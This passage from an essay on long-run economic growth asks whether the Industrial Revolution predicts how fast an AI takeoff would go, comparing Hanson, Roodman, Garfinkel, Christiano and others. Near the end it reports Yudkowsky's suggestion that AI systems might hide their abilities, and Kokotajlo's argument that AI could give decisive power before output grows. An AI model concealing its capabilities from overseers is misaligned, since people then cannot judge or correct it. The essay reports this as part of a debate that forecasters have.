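The switch to industry was much faster in years, but much slower in doublings of either kind. Someone who calls it abrupt because it took less than one farming doubling should also accept that the switch to farming was far more abrupt. Someone who counts in the new mode's doublings could call the first switch quick and the second extremely drawn out. (Output itself doubles about half as many times as the last row suggests, because growth during a switch averages roughly half the new rate.)

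The first column is less reliable than the second. Hanson's series has no observations between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC, so the doubling time for hunting depends on very few points. If that doubling time were really 20,000 years, the switch to farming would have taken about an eighth of a hunting doubling instead of a hundredth. The series also cannot show any acceleration within that gap.

### Half a doubling, a third or a quarter

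Hanson later described the switch to industry as faster than his own fit implies. In the post *Flexible Law Wins*, he wrote that growth was steady before both the farming and the industrial transitions, and that doubling times then fell by a factor of more than 150 "within a quarter of a previous doubling time". The fitted switch to farming took much less time than that. For industry, a quarter of a doubling is about 230 years, roughly half the duration in the table.

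Much of the difference comes from where the transition ends. The fitted curve approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. The new mode's weight is 10 per cent in 1806, 50 per cent in 2020 and 90 per cent in 2234, so half of the 430-year transition is a forecast. That forecast is implausible because world output would have to grow about 30-million-fold between 2020 and 2234. The curve also puts growth in 2010 at about 5 per cent a year, while conventional figures for that decade are nearer 3 per cent. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, the midpoint moved from 2020 to 2060, although the new doubling time hardly changed. He concluded that his model's timing was less reliable than its growth rates.

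The post gives the current doubling time as about fifteen years. If the transition ends at that rate, the middle 80 per cent of the rise in growth on the fitted curve falls between about 1714 and 1970. That is 256 years, or 28 per cent of a farming doubling. The sum of four exponentials gives similar results, with dates of 1696 and 1961 and a duration of 31 per cent of a doubling. These figures are better than the 430 years because they describe growth that has already happened, and they are fairly close to Hanson's quarter. But a fall in the doubling time from 900 years to 15 is only 60-fold. A 150-fold fall requires a doubling time of six years, so Hanson's sentence combines the shorter duration with the larger change.

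Most of Hanson's other statements fit a transition lasting a third of the previous doubling time better than one lasting a quarter. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he puts the acceleration to industry between 1600 and 1900, a third of a farming doubling time. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gives "a few centuries" and calls this much less than the previous doubling time, which overstates the difference if that doubling time was 900 years.

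*Testing My Growth Model* also treats the two transitions as equally smooth, with growth starting to accelerate around 100,000 years ago and nearly reaching full farming speed by 5,000 years ago. The farming transition would then have lasted about two-fifths of a hunting-era doubling time, compared with a hundredth in the fit. Hanson cites archaeologists who trace farming villages and complex tools to much earlier origins than their colleagues had assumed. This is some evidence for a slow start, but an early stone-tipped spear does not show how fast the population was growing.

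#### World totals and single countries

World figures also make industrialization look slower than it was in any one country. Suppose the world consists of three regions of equal size. Each grows at 0.1 per cent a year until it switches overnight to 2 per cent, the first in 1800, the second in 1870 and the third in 1950. World growth jumps to 0.7 per cent in 1800 and climbs to 1.3 per cent by 1870 as the first region becomes a larger part of the total. It jumps to 1.7 per cent when the second region switches, and reaches 2 per cent only in 1950. A smooth curve fitted to these world figures would have a low value of a, even though no region changed gradually. Hanson's explanation for the low value, that industry and farming helped each other to grow, is therefore only one possibility.

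Britain on its own changed faster than the world as a whole. On Crafts and Mills's estimates, growth in total output rose from 0.6 per cent a year before 1781 to a peak of 2.3 per cent in 1857. Those 76 years are 8 per cent of a 909-year doubling, the world's farming-era average. But British output was already doubling about every 116 years before 1781, so the change took two-thirds of a British doubling. British industrialization looks sudden against the world average partly because that average doesn't reflect how much Britain had already sped up.

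### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano's test for a slow AI takeoff is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. This avoids the need to date the beginning and end of a transition. The same should hold at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. A transition fails the test if output doubles in n years without ever having doubled in 4n years before that.

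A transition can pass the test and still be very fast. In a discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano gave an example in which AI output triples every year and adds to human output. If human output is 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total was about 1.01. Its rise to 2 was just short of a doubling, and slight growth in human output would make up the difference. If AI output quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling would take the total from 1.5 to 3. The total would have risen by only about half in the four years before that, so the transition would fail the test.

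#### World output

Using a series based mostly on DeLong's estimates, AI Impacts found two cases in the historical record where output doubled without first having doubled over a period at most four times as long. Both were in the early farming era. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The second case is less certain because there are so few estimates. Late in the hunting era, output took 15,000 years to grow by a third of the amount needed for a doubling, so at that pace a full doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

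Industrialization passed the test partly because world output had already doubled in the 300 years after 1300, having fallen over the previous two centuries. AI Impacts treats that doubling as a borderline case, since output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300 but had done so in the 1,200 years before 1200. Once the 300-year doubling was complete, any later doubling that took 75 years or more would pass automatically.

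Hanson's fitted curve, which smooths out the medieval decline and recovery, narrowly fails the test. Output on that curve first doubles within 150 years from 1614 to 1764, but it had grown by only 86 per cent in the 600 years before 1614. The pass in the recorded data is weaker evidence of a gradual transition than it seems, because it depends partly on a recovery that had nothing to do with industry. Both failures for the farming transition come from the part of the record with the worst data.

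#### English and British output

The same test gives a clearer result for a single country. Broadberry's growth rates for Great Britain after 1700 imply that output doubled between 1700 and about 1790, again by about 1830, and again by the early 1860s, so the doublings took roughly 90, 40 and 30 years. The second and third pass the test easily, since each took well over a quarter as long as the one before.

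To pass the test, the 90-year doubling must follow one that took no more than 360 years. England's population roughly doubled between 1450 and 1630 as it recovered from the plague, and output per person had almost no trend, so total output doubled in about 180 years. That passes, but it again relies on a recovery. Comparing the 1270s with 1700 avoids most of that problem. Output per person about doubled between those dates while population changed much less, which implies that total output took between 300 and 400 years to double. That range includes the 360-year limit, so the result is unclear without the recovery.

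Britain would have failed at the next step only if output had doubled in less than about 22 years after 1790, which requires growth of more than 3 per cent a year. Deane and Cole estimated growth of about 3 per cent for the early nineteenth century, so even the figures that gradualists later revised downwards would have been near the limit.

Income per person also passes. It took about 425 years to double by 1700, then doubled again in the 155 years to 1855. Total output grew almost sevenfold during those 155 years.

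## One accelerating process or a change of regime

British output doubled in about 90 years after 1700, then in 40 and then in 30. World output followed a similar pattern over a longer period. One explanation is continuous acceleration, in which larger economies grow faster and industrialization continued a trend as old as farming. The other is that industrialization was a change of regime. On this view, farming economies grew slowly, with no lasting tendency to speed up, until a barrier fell or a new feedback loop began. Both explanations fit the broad rise in growth since 1700, so the dispute is mainly about what happened before then.

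### Why a larger economy might grow faster

The economist Michael Kremer made the best-known case for continuous acceleration in 1993. He started from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, just as many farmers can copy the design of a plough that only one of them can use at a time. If each person has the same small chance of improving on existing methods, a population twice as large improves them twice as fast. In a Malthusian economy, population keeps pace with technology, so the larger population also grows at twice the rate.

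The general formula is:

g = s × y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy or population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's argument. Kremer estimated B at slightly above 1 for world population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates B at 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, with a standard error of 0.05. AI Impacts found that in DeLong's figures a doubling of world output multiplies its yearly increase by about 2.8 to 3.4, which corresponds to a B of 0.5 to 0.75.

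With B at 0.55, doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the last. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next three take 68, 47 and 32. These times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them has a finite sum:

100 / (1 − 0.683) = 315 years

Output would therefore double infinitely many times within 315 years. Solving the formula for the time that remains gives:

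years left = 1 / (B × g)

Under the formula, an economy growing at 1 per cent a year would become infinite in 182 years, and one growing at 3 per cent would do so in 61. No real economy can become infinite, so the formula must fail at some point. Roodman suggests that it leaves out things that matter more as growth speeds up, such as limited natural resources.

Growth of this kind easily passes Christiano's doubling test. Each doubling takes 1.46 times as long as the next, and the test allows a factor of four. Growth would pass with any value of B below 2.

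In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman shows how ordinary investment can produce this acceleration. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles all four, output quadruples, because twice the labour, capital and skills produce twice as much and better technology doubles that again. Four times the output pays for four times as much investment, so the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold. Standard growth models don't produce this result because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes.

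### Barriers and new feedbacks

Garfinkel finds a change of regime more plausible, partly because farming and industrial economies differ in so many ways. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argues, like Wrigley, that coal freed the economy from relying on plants for energy. He adds that in farming economies, most people had no schooling and organized research contributed almost nothing to growth. Mokyr instead argues that industrial growth lasted because practical and scientific knowledge, which he calls "useful knowledge", began to reinforce each other.

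Robert Allen's explanation combines an accelerating process with a change of regime. Expanding trade raised English wages, and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that used coal to save labour. The machines raised productivity and eventually wages, which made further inventions worthwhile.

Garfinkel also doubts that the number of people can explain so much. On some versions of Kremer's theory, he argues, a world of hunter-gatherers as populous as ours would soon innovate faster than we do, though he admits that he is stretching the theory unfairly. Roodman replies that economists' definition of technology includes institutions and culture, which may also improve faster when more societies try different arrangements. Including them makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any cause of growth then counts as technology.

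### How surprising was output in 1820?

Roodman's full model adds random shocks to the formula, so it produces a range of possible histories. He plotted twenty simulations starting in 10,000 BC. Growth explodes by 3000 BC in one of them and has still not exploded by AD 5000 in others. Actual world output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

To test whether industrialization broke the trend, Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so under the model, output at least that high had a probability of about 5 per cent. In the discussion of Garfinkel's work, he gives a p-value of about 0.1, the figure one gets by also counting equally extreme low results.

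This is weak evidence of a break. Roodman repeated the exercise for 14 dates, and even if his model were correct, at least one of 14 independent results would be that high about half the time. But someone looking for the Industrial Revolution might well have chosen 1820 in advance.

A more serious problem with treating 1820 as a test of industrialization is that, in Roodman's data, population growth accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the growth in world output between 1700 and 1820. Population grew from 603 million to 1,042 million, while output per person rose only from $658 to $712 in 1990 prices. Some of the fastest population growth was in China, which had no industrial revolution at the time. Garfinkel attributes China's growth largely to maize and potatoes from the Americas and to wider markets.

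The results for later dates are stronger evidence against the model. Output was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, even though Roodman refitted the model each time to include the earlier growth. If the results are independent, the chance of this at three given dates is one in a thousand. The four most recent results, all since 1990, are low. A change of regime could produce this pattern if growth first jumped above the old trend and then settled at a steady rate. A long run of good luck followed by a long run of bad luck could also produce it.

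### Guesses about the ancient world

Garfinkel's main objection is that nobody knows how fast the world economy grew before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the formula to population data up to 1700, his confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not rule out constant growth.

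Giving more weight to longer intervals made B significantly greater than zero, but mostly because of a single interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without it, B was not significantly greater than zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution. A positive B over the whole series can't distinguish one accelerating process from a change of regime, because a population that was constant until 1700 and then grew by 2 per cent a year would also produce a positive B.

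Roodman objected that Garfinkel was often testing whether B is 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0. Growth would still accelerate if B were 0.3, which is within Garfinkel's interval. Garfinkel accepted this and proposed that, with perfect data for 5000 BC to 1700, an estimate significantly below 0.5 would count against continuous acceleration. The upper end of his interval is almost exactly 0.5, so his regression is inconclusive even by this standard.

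Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, argued that growth sped up well before industrialisation. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have produced a 13,000-fold increase over the previous 10,000 years. The usual estimates imply an increase of only about 40-fold, so growth must have been slower at first. But he conceded that this depends on the figure for AD 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives an increase of about 100-fold over the earlier period, much closer to the estimates. He agreed that the figures for AD 1–1500 were too unreliable to show acceleration, but pointed out that dropping them also removes some of the best evidence against acceleration.

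Archaeologists have newer population estimates for some regions, based on counts of radiocarbon-dated charcoal, bones and other remains. Many of these series show a burst of population growth, often around the start of intensive farming, followed by a plateau or decline. Roodman thought this was the best part of Garfinkel's work and that growth may well be episodic. Christiano was less impressed, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. He also suspected that researchers were dating the start of intensive farming by when population began to rise, in which case the matching dates would not show that the two were linked.

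### The price of extra parameters

Christiano argued that a model with separate growth modes, like Hanson's, should start at a disadvantage because it has more parameters. Roodman's model has four parameters, including one for the size of the shocks. A model with three modes needs a growth rate for each, plus dates or starting levels to set when each takes over.

Suppose each extra parameter has ten equally plausible values, only one of which fits the data. A model with three extra parameters then has a thousand versions, each with a thousandth of the model's prior probability. Its best version would have to fit a thousand times better than a simpler model for the data to support both models equally. The actual penalty for extra parameters depends on how precisely the data determine each one, and with such poor early data it may be much smaller.

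Garfinkel replied that simplicity should not outweigh what historians know about how differently farming and industrial economies worked. Christiano answered that a long list of differences is a reason to expect gradual change, because causes that vary independently tend to average out, and a sudden change would require them all to shift together. Garfinkel thought they had shifted within the same few centuries, and that economic historians such as Allen had found links between them.

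Christiano objected that world growth kept accelerating after 1500 instead of jumping to a new constant rate. Garfinkel replied that he would not expect a clean jump, because a transition could take centuries and spread unevenly. This reply is reasonable, but it makes a change of regime hard to test, because few data series after 1500 could count against a transition that can have any shape and last for several centuries.

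#### Errors that come in runs

Roodman argued that his objection to how Hanson judged fit applied to the whole debate, because any curve fits any data if there are no restrictions on the errors. Errors are usually required to be independent, which means that a curve being too low at one date doesn't make it more likely to be too low at the next.

His own model does not fully meet this requirement. It fails his tests when he uses annual data after 1950. With one observation per decade it passes one of them, though he warns that it may pass only because there are fewer observations. Christiano noted that stagnation is more likely to persist from one period to the next than the model assumes. Allowing for this would make the run of high results between 1820 and 1913 less surprising and the model's forecasts less certain.

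A fair comparison would give both views the same data and the same freedom to include shocks. Roodman said he had seen no simple set of equations that produces repeated episodes of faster growth. Hansen and Prescott's model produces one such episode, when producers switch to a method that does not need land. It does not explain the earlier rise of farming.

### Why Britain and not China

The world total can accelerate continuously even if every region goes through a change of regime, because regional breaks at different dates can add up to a smooth total. Christiano accepted a version of this argument, in which a small, fast-growing group has little effect on the total until it makes up a large share.

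Regional differences are also a problem for Kremer's mechanism. Eighteenth-century China had many times more people than Britain, but Garfinkel reports that historians usually find very little technical progress in China in that period. He adds that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, a difference unrelated to population size. Institutions can hold growth back, and they might have done so everywhere before 1700.

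Christiano answered that the theory describes the world as a whole and is accurate only to within about 500 years. He thought China would probably have industrialized within a few centuries of Europe. If so, the theory could be right about the long trend while historians are right about why the change began in Britain around 1780. Many economic historians doubt that China was moving toward industrialization, but nobody can check, because British industry changed the rest of the world first.

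### A sudden rise from an unchanging process

Even a very sharp acceleration would not prove that the underlying process had changed. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, explain the Industrial Revolution by people tinkering with goods they already have. An inventor may improve one good or combine several, as when gliders and petrol engines became aeroplanes. If M is the number of kinds of goods, then:

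new goods = P × (α₁ × single goods + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × groups of three + α₄ × groups of four)

P and the α terms set the chance that an attempt succeeds, and they stay constant while the number of possible combinations rises with the number of goods. Ten goods can form 210 different groups of four, and twenty can form 4,845. The variety of goods therefore grows very slowly for a long time and then explodes.

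When M is large, groups of four outnumber all the other combinations, and their number grows roughly as M^4. The growth rate of M is then proportional to M^3, which is the earlier formula with B equal to 3. Each doubling in the variety of goods takes an eighth as long as the one before, so this process would fail a four-to-one doubling test even though it follows the same formula throughout.

Koppl and colleagues chose parameters that roughly reproduce world output from AD 1 to 2015. The fit is a modest achievement because they took population from historical estimates, and population growth accounts for most of the growth in output before 1820. They conclude that a takeoff was certain to happen eventually and that it happened in England largely by accident.

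Institutions matter more in their own equation than this suggests. They accept that rulers who seize property discourage invention and so lower P, but argue that this only delays the takeoff. The waiting time is inversely proportional to P, so if the process has run for 200,000 years, as they suppose, a P 1 per cent lower throughout would have delayed the Industrial Revolution by about 2,000 years. The theory therefore leaves historians to explain why it happened around AD 1800 rather than AD 3800.

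### Growth between AD 1 and 1700

The two views differ most about the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The table compares growth rates in Roodman's data with those of a smooth curve that uses his B value of 0.55 and becomes infinite in 2047, the median date in his preferred estimate. Rates are in per cent a year.

| Period | Roodman's data | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06 | 0.04 |
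| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1913–2019 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

On the smooth curve, output grows 25-fold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had kept growing at its average rate for 5000 BC to AD 1, it would have grown about 3.5-fold. In the data it grew fivefold, much closer to steady growth. Roodman's model can accommodate the shortfall because it allows for large shocks.

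But his uncertainty range for AD 1 is 75 per cent either way. If output that year was half the usual estimate, it grew tenfold by 1700, while the steady rate would imply less than threefold growth. The data would then be closer to the accelerating curve. Better estimating the world's population in Roman times would do more to settle the question than fitting another model to the same figures.

Data from regions that had little contact before 1500 would provide independent tests. Roodman considered using such data but found the series for the Americas too short and uncertain. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that studying it separately changes little.

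England has much better records, and they favour a change of regime. The smooth curve implies that world output grew by an average of 0.3 per cent a year between 1250 and 1600. In a Malthusian economy where land is as important as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England, that would require productivity to grow by about 1.6 per cent a decade, or by three-quarters over the whole period. They found no such growth in England before 1600; in fact, they found no productivity growth at all. But England had only a tiny share of the world's people, and its growth could have lagged behind the world average for centuries. China would be a fairer test because of its size. Christiano thought China's population series was the only one Garfinkel discussed that should count as evidence by itself, and he expected a noisy version of continuous acceleration to fit it better than separate growth modes.

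## Industrialization as evidence about the speed of AI takeoff

Writers who use the Industrial Revolution to forecast AI takeoff need to know how long industrialization took. They must also assume that AI will cause the same kind of transition, and decide whether to expect it to take the same number of years or the same number of doublings of output. That choice affects the forecast far more than the dates of industrialization, which are what historians mostly argue about.

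### From 270 years to seven

If industrialization ran from 1600, when English productivity began to grow, to 1870, when incomes had been rising quickly for decades, it took 270 years. An AI takeoff of the same length that began in 2020 would end in 2290. The estimate is much shorter if length is measured in doublings of world output. In the farming era, output doubled about once every 900 years, so industrialization lasted 0.3 of a doubling. Output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and doubles in about 23 years, so 0.3 of a doubling would take about seven years.

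The table repeats the calculation with other dates and other doubling times.

| Dates of industrialization | Earlier doubling time | Fraction of a doubling | Equivalent today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 900 years (world, farming era) | 0.30 | 7 years |
| 1760–1840 | 900 years (world, farming era) | 0.09 | 2 years |
| 1600–1870 | 365 years (world, 1500–1700) | 0.74 | 17 years |
| 1781–1857 | 116 years (Britain before 1781) | 0.66 | 15 years |

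When the length of industrialization is measured in doublings, the textbook dates of 1760–1840 give a forecast of two years for AI takeoff, and a transition of 270 years gives seven. Measuring the longer transition in calendar years instead raises the forecast to 270 years. Someone can therefore believe that industrialization was gradual and still expect AI takeoff to last less than a decade.

Doublings of the economy are a better unit than years if the transition depends on things that a growing economy accumulates, such as machines and technical knowledge. Years are better if it depends on things that growth does not speed up, such as the length of a working life or the time it takes to change a law. Industrialization depended on both kinds of things.

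The earlier change from hunting to farming provides a rough test of whether to forecast a transition's length in years or as a fraction of the previous era's doubling time. On Hanson's fitted curve, that change took 2,400 years, about a hundredth of a hunting-era doubling. A forecast that industrialization would also take 2,400 years would have been nine times too long. Applying the same fraction to the farming-era doubling time would have given about nine years, which is thirty times too short. If hunters' output doubled every 20,000 years, the second forecast would have been about 110 years, which is much closer. The evidence on hunters is too poor to show which unit works better.

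Even a seven-year takeoff may be classified differently under different definitions. On Bostrom's scale, as AI Impacts reports it, a takeoff that lasts months or years is "moderate". Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, so a seven-year takeoff could well be slow. Suppose the growth rate rises by the same proportion every year for seven years, from 3 per cent to the rate at which output doubles annually. Output then grows 3.6-fold in the last four years of the rise, so a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. A takeoff of this shape counts as slow as long as the growth rate rises by less than about 93 per cent a year.

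### The case for decades

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, uses steam and electricity as evidence in *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress). Someone who saw Newcomen's engine in 1712 might have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because people needed them to carry goods to and from stations. Steam engines were too heavy for most fields, so farms had to wait for the internal combustion engine.

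Crawford guesses that the AI transition will take decades. He notes that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and he expects each transition to be shorter than the last. He thinks sustained double-digit growth is possible after the AI transition. In 2024, he also pointed to AI's poor planning and fact-checking, but that part of his case is weaker now that AI systems can complete much longer tasks.

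The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, as Narayanan summarizes their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in slides. Their argument does not depend on AI being weak. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, remarks that before ChatGPT most people would have thought "decades" was fast.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages. Developers improve models, then turn them into useful products. Users learn to work with the products, and finally organizations and laws change to suit them. Better models speed up only part of this process. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that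 a breakthrough in capabilities should not change anyone's opinion of their thesis.

They have become somewhat more cautious in their claims about AI that improves itself. In the 2025 guide, they said self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. But self-improvement is the main reason other writers expect a fast takeoff, so the new condition covers much of their disagreement with him.

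Hanson's work on growth modes inspired much of the case for a fast takeoff, but he now supports the slow case. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he argues that today's AI is a general-purpose technology like steam, electricity and the personal computer, and will take decades to noticeably affect GDP growth or employment. He compares the excitement about it to the dot-com boom of the 1990s. He still expects transformative AI eventually.

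The best historical support for a gradual AI takeoff comes from Crafts's work, such as his findings that Britain's growth accelerated gradually and that the lags were about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. But a long delay can still end in a surge, as it did in electrified factories. Steam and electricity also spread within the industrial era, so their lags are a good guide to AI only if AI is another technology of that era rather than the start of a new growth mode.

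### The case for years

Hanson's growth modes suggest a much faster change. In his sum of exponentials, growth sped up about 270-fold from hunting to farming and about 60-fold from farming to industry. If the next mode brings a similar increase, output that now doubles every 15 years would double every three weeks to three months. If the transition again took a third of the previous mode's doubling time, it would last about five years. Such a takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. But two past transitions, one of them very poorly documented, are a weak basis for predicting a third.

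Tom Davidson relied more on economic theory in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which defines explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30 per cent a year. He starts from Kremer's feedback loop between population and technology, which weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. He argues that AI could restore the loop, because an economy could spend its extra output on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report, called it balanced, partly because it included competing views of historical growth. Garfinkel's doubts about ancient population figures weaken the historical part of Davidson's argument, but not the claim that AI could restart the loop.

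*The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, considers how fast growth in physical production could follow. It suggests that AI could first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then build more robots and factories, and the number of robots could double about once a year. These are estimates of what might be technically possible, and they can't be tested against any previous industrialization.

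The economist Anton Korinek, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic, also expects rapid change if AI takes over AI research entirely. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports his warning that this could set off a growth explosion within three years.

#### What happens if people are still needed for some tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest step in at least 200 years of automation, starting with machines such as the spinning jenny. Clancy explains in *What if we could automate invention?* that their models produce accelerating growth if machines take over the whole process of invention, but steady growth if people remain necessary for a sufficiently important part of it.

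Suppose a research project has ten stages, each of which takes a month, and AI makes one more stage instantaneous every year. After five years, a project takes five months, so research is twice as fast. After nine years it is ten times as fast, up from five times a year earlier. Research can never get faster than that if the tenth stage always needs a person, but the limit disappears if AI can do that stage too.

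Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, calls such stages "weak links". He expects them to slow AI's effects but still thinks AI will probably change the economy profoundly over several decades. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and he thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent if AI eventually removed almost all the weak links. (Jones joined Anthropic after finishing the article.) Weak links are usually a reason to expect slow change, but the example shows that they can also make most of the acceleration arrive late.

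Galor (2026), in *The Third Great Transition*, applies the idea behind unified growth theory to AI. In his new theory, productivity growth can remain stable while AI improves toward a threshold at which it begins to innovate by itself. The economy then moves to much faster growth, or to growth that keeps accelerating. The theory coherently explains how a sudden change could follow steady growth, but it is hard to test in advance, because productivity growth could also be steady if no threshold existed.

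### Continuous progress can still be fast

Christiano expects AI to improve continuously but to transform the economy quickly. He argues that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI system should exist a little earlier and already be valuable. One section of his 2018 essay is titled "Slower takeoff means faster progress". In a slow takeoff, weaker systems change the economy a great deal before the most powerful ones arrive.

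Davidson's later model is similar. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The essay compares this with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

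*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Christiano's view with a chart of British output, and jokes that the Industrial Revolution cannot be seen in it. The chart supports his view less than it appears to, because a curve can look smooth even if it contains the break that Crafts and Mills found in 1781, and because some quite abrupt changes would count as slow under Christiano's test.

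The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that progress often looks smooth only after people have worked out what to measure. In an example from the same essay, an AI's IQ triples every year. Only a few researchers notice the rise from 5 to 15, but the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress has not changed. Yudkowsky adds that regulation could keep moderately capable AI out of the economy, and that AI systems might hide their abilities. Economic output could then show little effect until very late. Christiano replies that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it. This is a good argument against a jump from nothing, but it does not show how long the mediocre stage would last.

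Christiano has also become less confident that AI takeoff will pass his own test. In the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a takeoff that fails it from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50. Most of that probability was on takeoffs that would narrowly fail. He still expected AI and human workers to complement each other, which would make early AI more valuable and slow the takeoff. Another participant thought the tasks left to people would slow the whole system so much that combining AI with human workers would add very little.

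### European conquest before faster growth

If AI could give someone decisive power before it raised output, growth would be a poor measure of takeoff. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that something similar happened before the Industrial Revolution. By 1700 European states controlled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be following its old trend. He thinks other societies could no longer have reversed Europe's rise.

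Christiano replied that European growth was already unusual by then. He compared rates of population growth, shown here in per cent a year, and thought figures for individual countries were more reliable than world figures.

| | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Spain | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| World | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Even 0.14 per cent a year was fast by earlier standards. Growth at that rate over the 6,000 years to AD 1000 would have multiplied the population by more than 4,000, while the usual estimates imply that it grew about 50-fold.

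Kokotajlo accepted that output in the leading countries was a better measure than world output. He admitted that the observer he had imagined, who would not suspect a new growth mode until 1700, now looked "pretty silly". He concluded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence for a gap between power and growth than he had thought, though he still considered such a gap plausible for AI. Christiano said he could be wrong about the numbers. He also agreed that he would not be surprised if American output doubled in 15 years and then in seven before an observer was ready to say a new growth mode had begun. By the end, neither was sure how much they disagreed.

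Christiano's British figures overstate how unusual growth was before 1700. England's population was recovering from the plague for much of that period and in 1630 was no larger than in 1300. The growth in English productivity and industrial employment after 1600 is better evidence that an observer could have noticed a change. But Spain's history supports Kokotajlo. Spain conquered a huge empire while its population grew hardly any faster than before, so at least one state gained enormous power without growth at home visibly speeding up.

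The same could happen with AI because power and growth require different things. To raise national output, firms have to use AI in millions of workplaces, at a lower cost than human workers. A government or company might gain a military or political advantage from a few systems, even if each cost a million dollars a day to run, and it could keep its best systems secret. Kokotajlo also describes the opposite case, in which AI makes the economy boom for years before it threatens anyone's control. Spain's conquests show that power can shift without an economic boom, but they cannot show which would come first with AI. The Spaniards conquered societies that had had no earlier contact with them and no immunity to their diseases, whereas governments are already watching AI develop.

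### From land to labour

Some writers think AI could free growth from its dependence on human labour, as coal and steam helped free it from land. Firms cannot quickly create more workers, just as farmers could not create more land. If AI could do all the work, including building chips and power stations, output would no longer depend on the number of people.

A standard growth model shows how much this might matter. If capital grows in line with output, then in the long run:

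growth of income per person = productivity growth / labour's share of income

This resembles Tepper and Borowiecki's measure, with labour in place of land. If productivity grows by 1 per cent a year and labour receives 60 per cent of income, income per person grows by 1.7 per cent. At a labour share of 45 per cent it grows by 2.2 per cent, and at a share of 10 per cent it grows by 10 per cent. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when labour's share is already small.

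Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model a decline of this kind. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and American output grows by about 15 per cent a year. In the simple formula, the smaller labour share adds only half a percentage point to growth, so nearly all the boom would have to come from much faster productivity growth as AI took over tasks. For comparison, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's exponent fell from 0.54 to 0.29 over a century.

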